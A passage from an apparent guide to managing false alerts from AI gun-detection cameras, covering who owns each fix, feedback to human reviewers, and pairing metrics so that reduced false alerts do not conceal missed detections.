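*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security, concludes that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to turn confirmed outcomes into changes to the detector without creating blind spots. A school or shop can start with something simpler, by giving every kind of fix an owner and a test:

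| Fix | Owner | Test for missed events |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or move a camera | Site maintenance | Carry a replica through the view |
| Repair a door contact or exit sensor | Door contractor | Open the door without a card |
| Remove or replace a watchlist picture | Watchlist manager | Check that people who should be listed still have a usable picture |
| Correct a schedule | Building manager | Open the door outside permitted hours |
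| Change a threshold or exclusion | Head of security, in writing | Repeat the staged trials |
| Retrain the detector | Supplier, with the site's approval | Run the stored gun videos and test at other sites |

Someone also has to decide which owner receives each false alert and follow up on late repairs. Otherwise, the maintenance team may assume the supplier is fixing camera 3 while the supplier waits for someone to clean it.

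The person who reported the false alert should hear what caused it and what happened next, for example, "Hockey sticks set off the alert. We moved the rack on 9 October, and camera 8 has had no false alerts since." The reviewer also learns from this that earlier experience with camera 8 no longer applies.

Telling reviewers about their mistakes may improve their judgement, but the evidence is limited. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people tried to identify fake videos, learned the right answer for each and then judged the same videos again. On one set, accuracy rose from 63.30% to 67.98%. That is a small gain given that they had already been told the answers, and 18% of the judgements that were right the first time became wrong. Reviewers should therefore see the picture again with the explanation, and also practise on new pictures.

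### Measures that don't hide missed events

A falling number of false alerts is good news only if the detector still finds guns. Switching off cameras 3, 8 and 12 would remove the same 300 false alerts as repairing them. Each measure therefore needs another beside it that would reveal this kind of false improvement:

| Measure | How it can mislead | Publish it with |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per week | Falls if someone switches off a camera or raises the threshold | Camera running hours and staged detection rate |
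| Precision | Rises if reviewers wrongly confirm alerts, or if the detector flags only obvious guns | Blind re-review results and staged detection rate |
| Staged detection rate | Stays high if staff repeat the easiest trials | Number of trials for each condition and type of gun |
| Missed events found by other means | Stays at zero if nobody looks | Number of searches, audits and incidents checked |
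| Time from report to repair | Falls if staff close jobs without fixing the cause | Repeat alerts from the same source |

The schools could report that false alerts fell from 480 to 180 after the repairs and that every camera kept running. They could also report that the detector flagged 57 of 60 staged guns before the repairs and 56 of 60 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. They should still watch the recordings of the four trials missed after the repairs, because all four might come from camera 12, which someone has just turned away from the doors.
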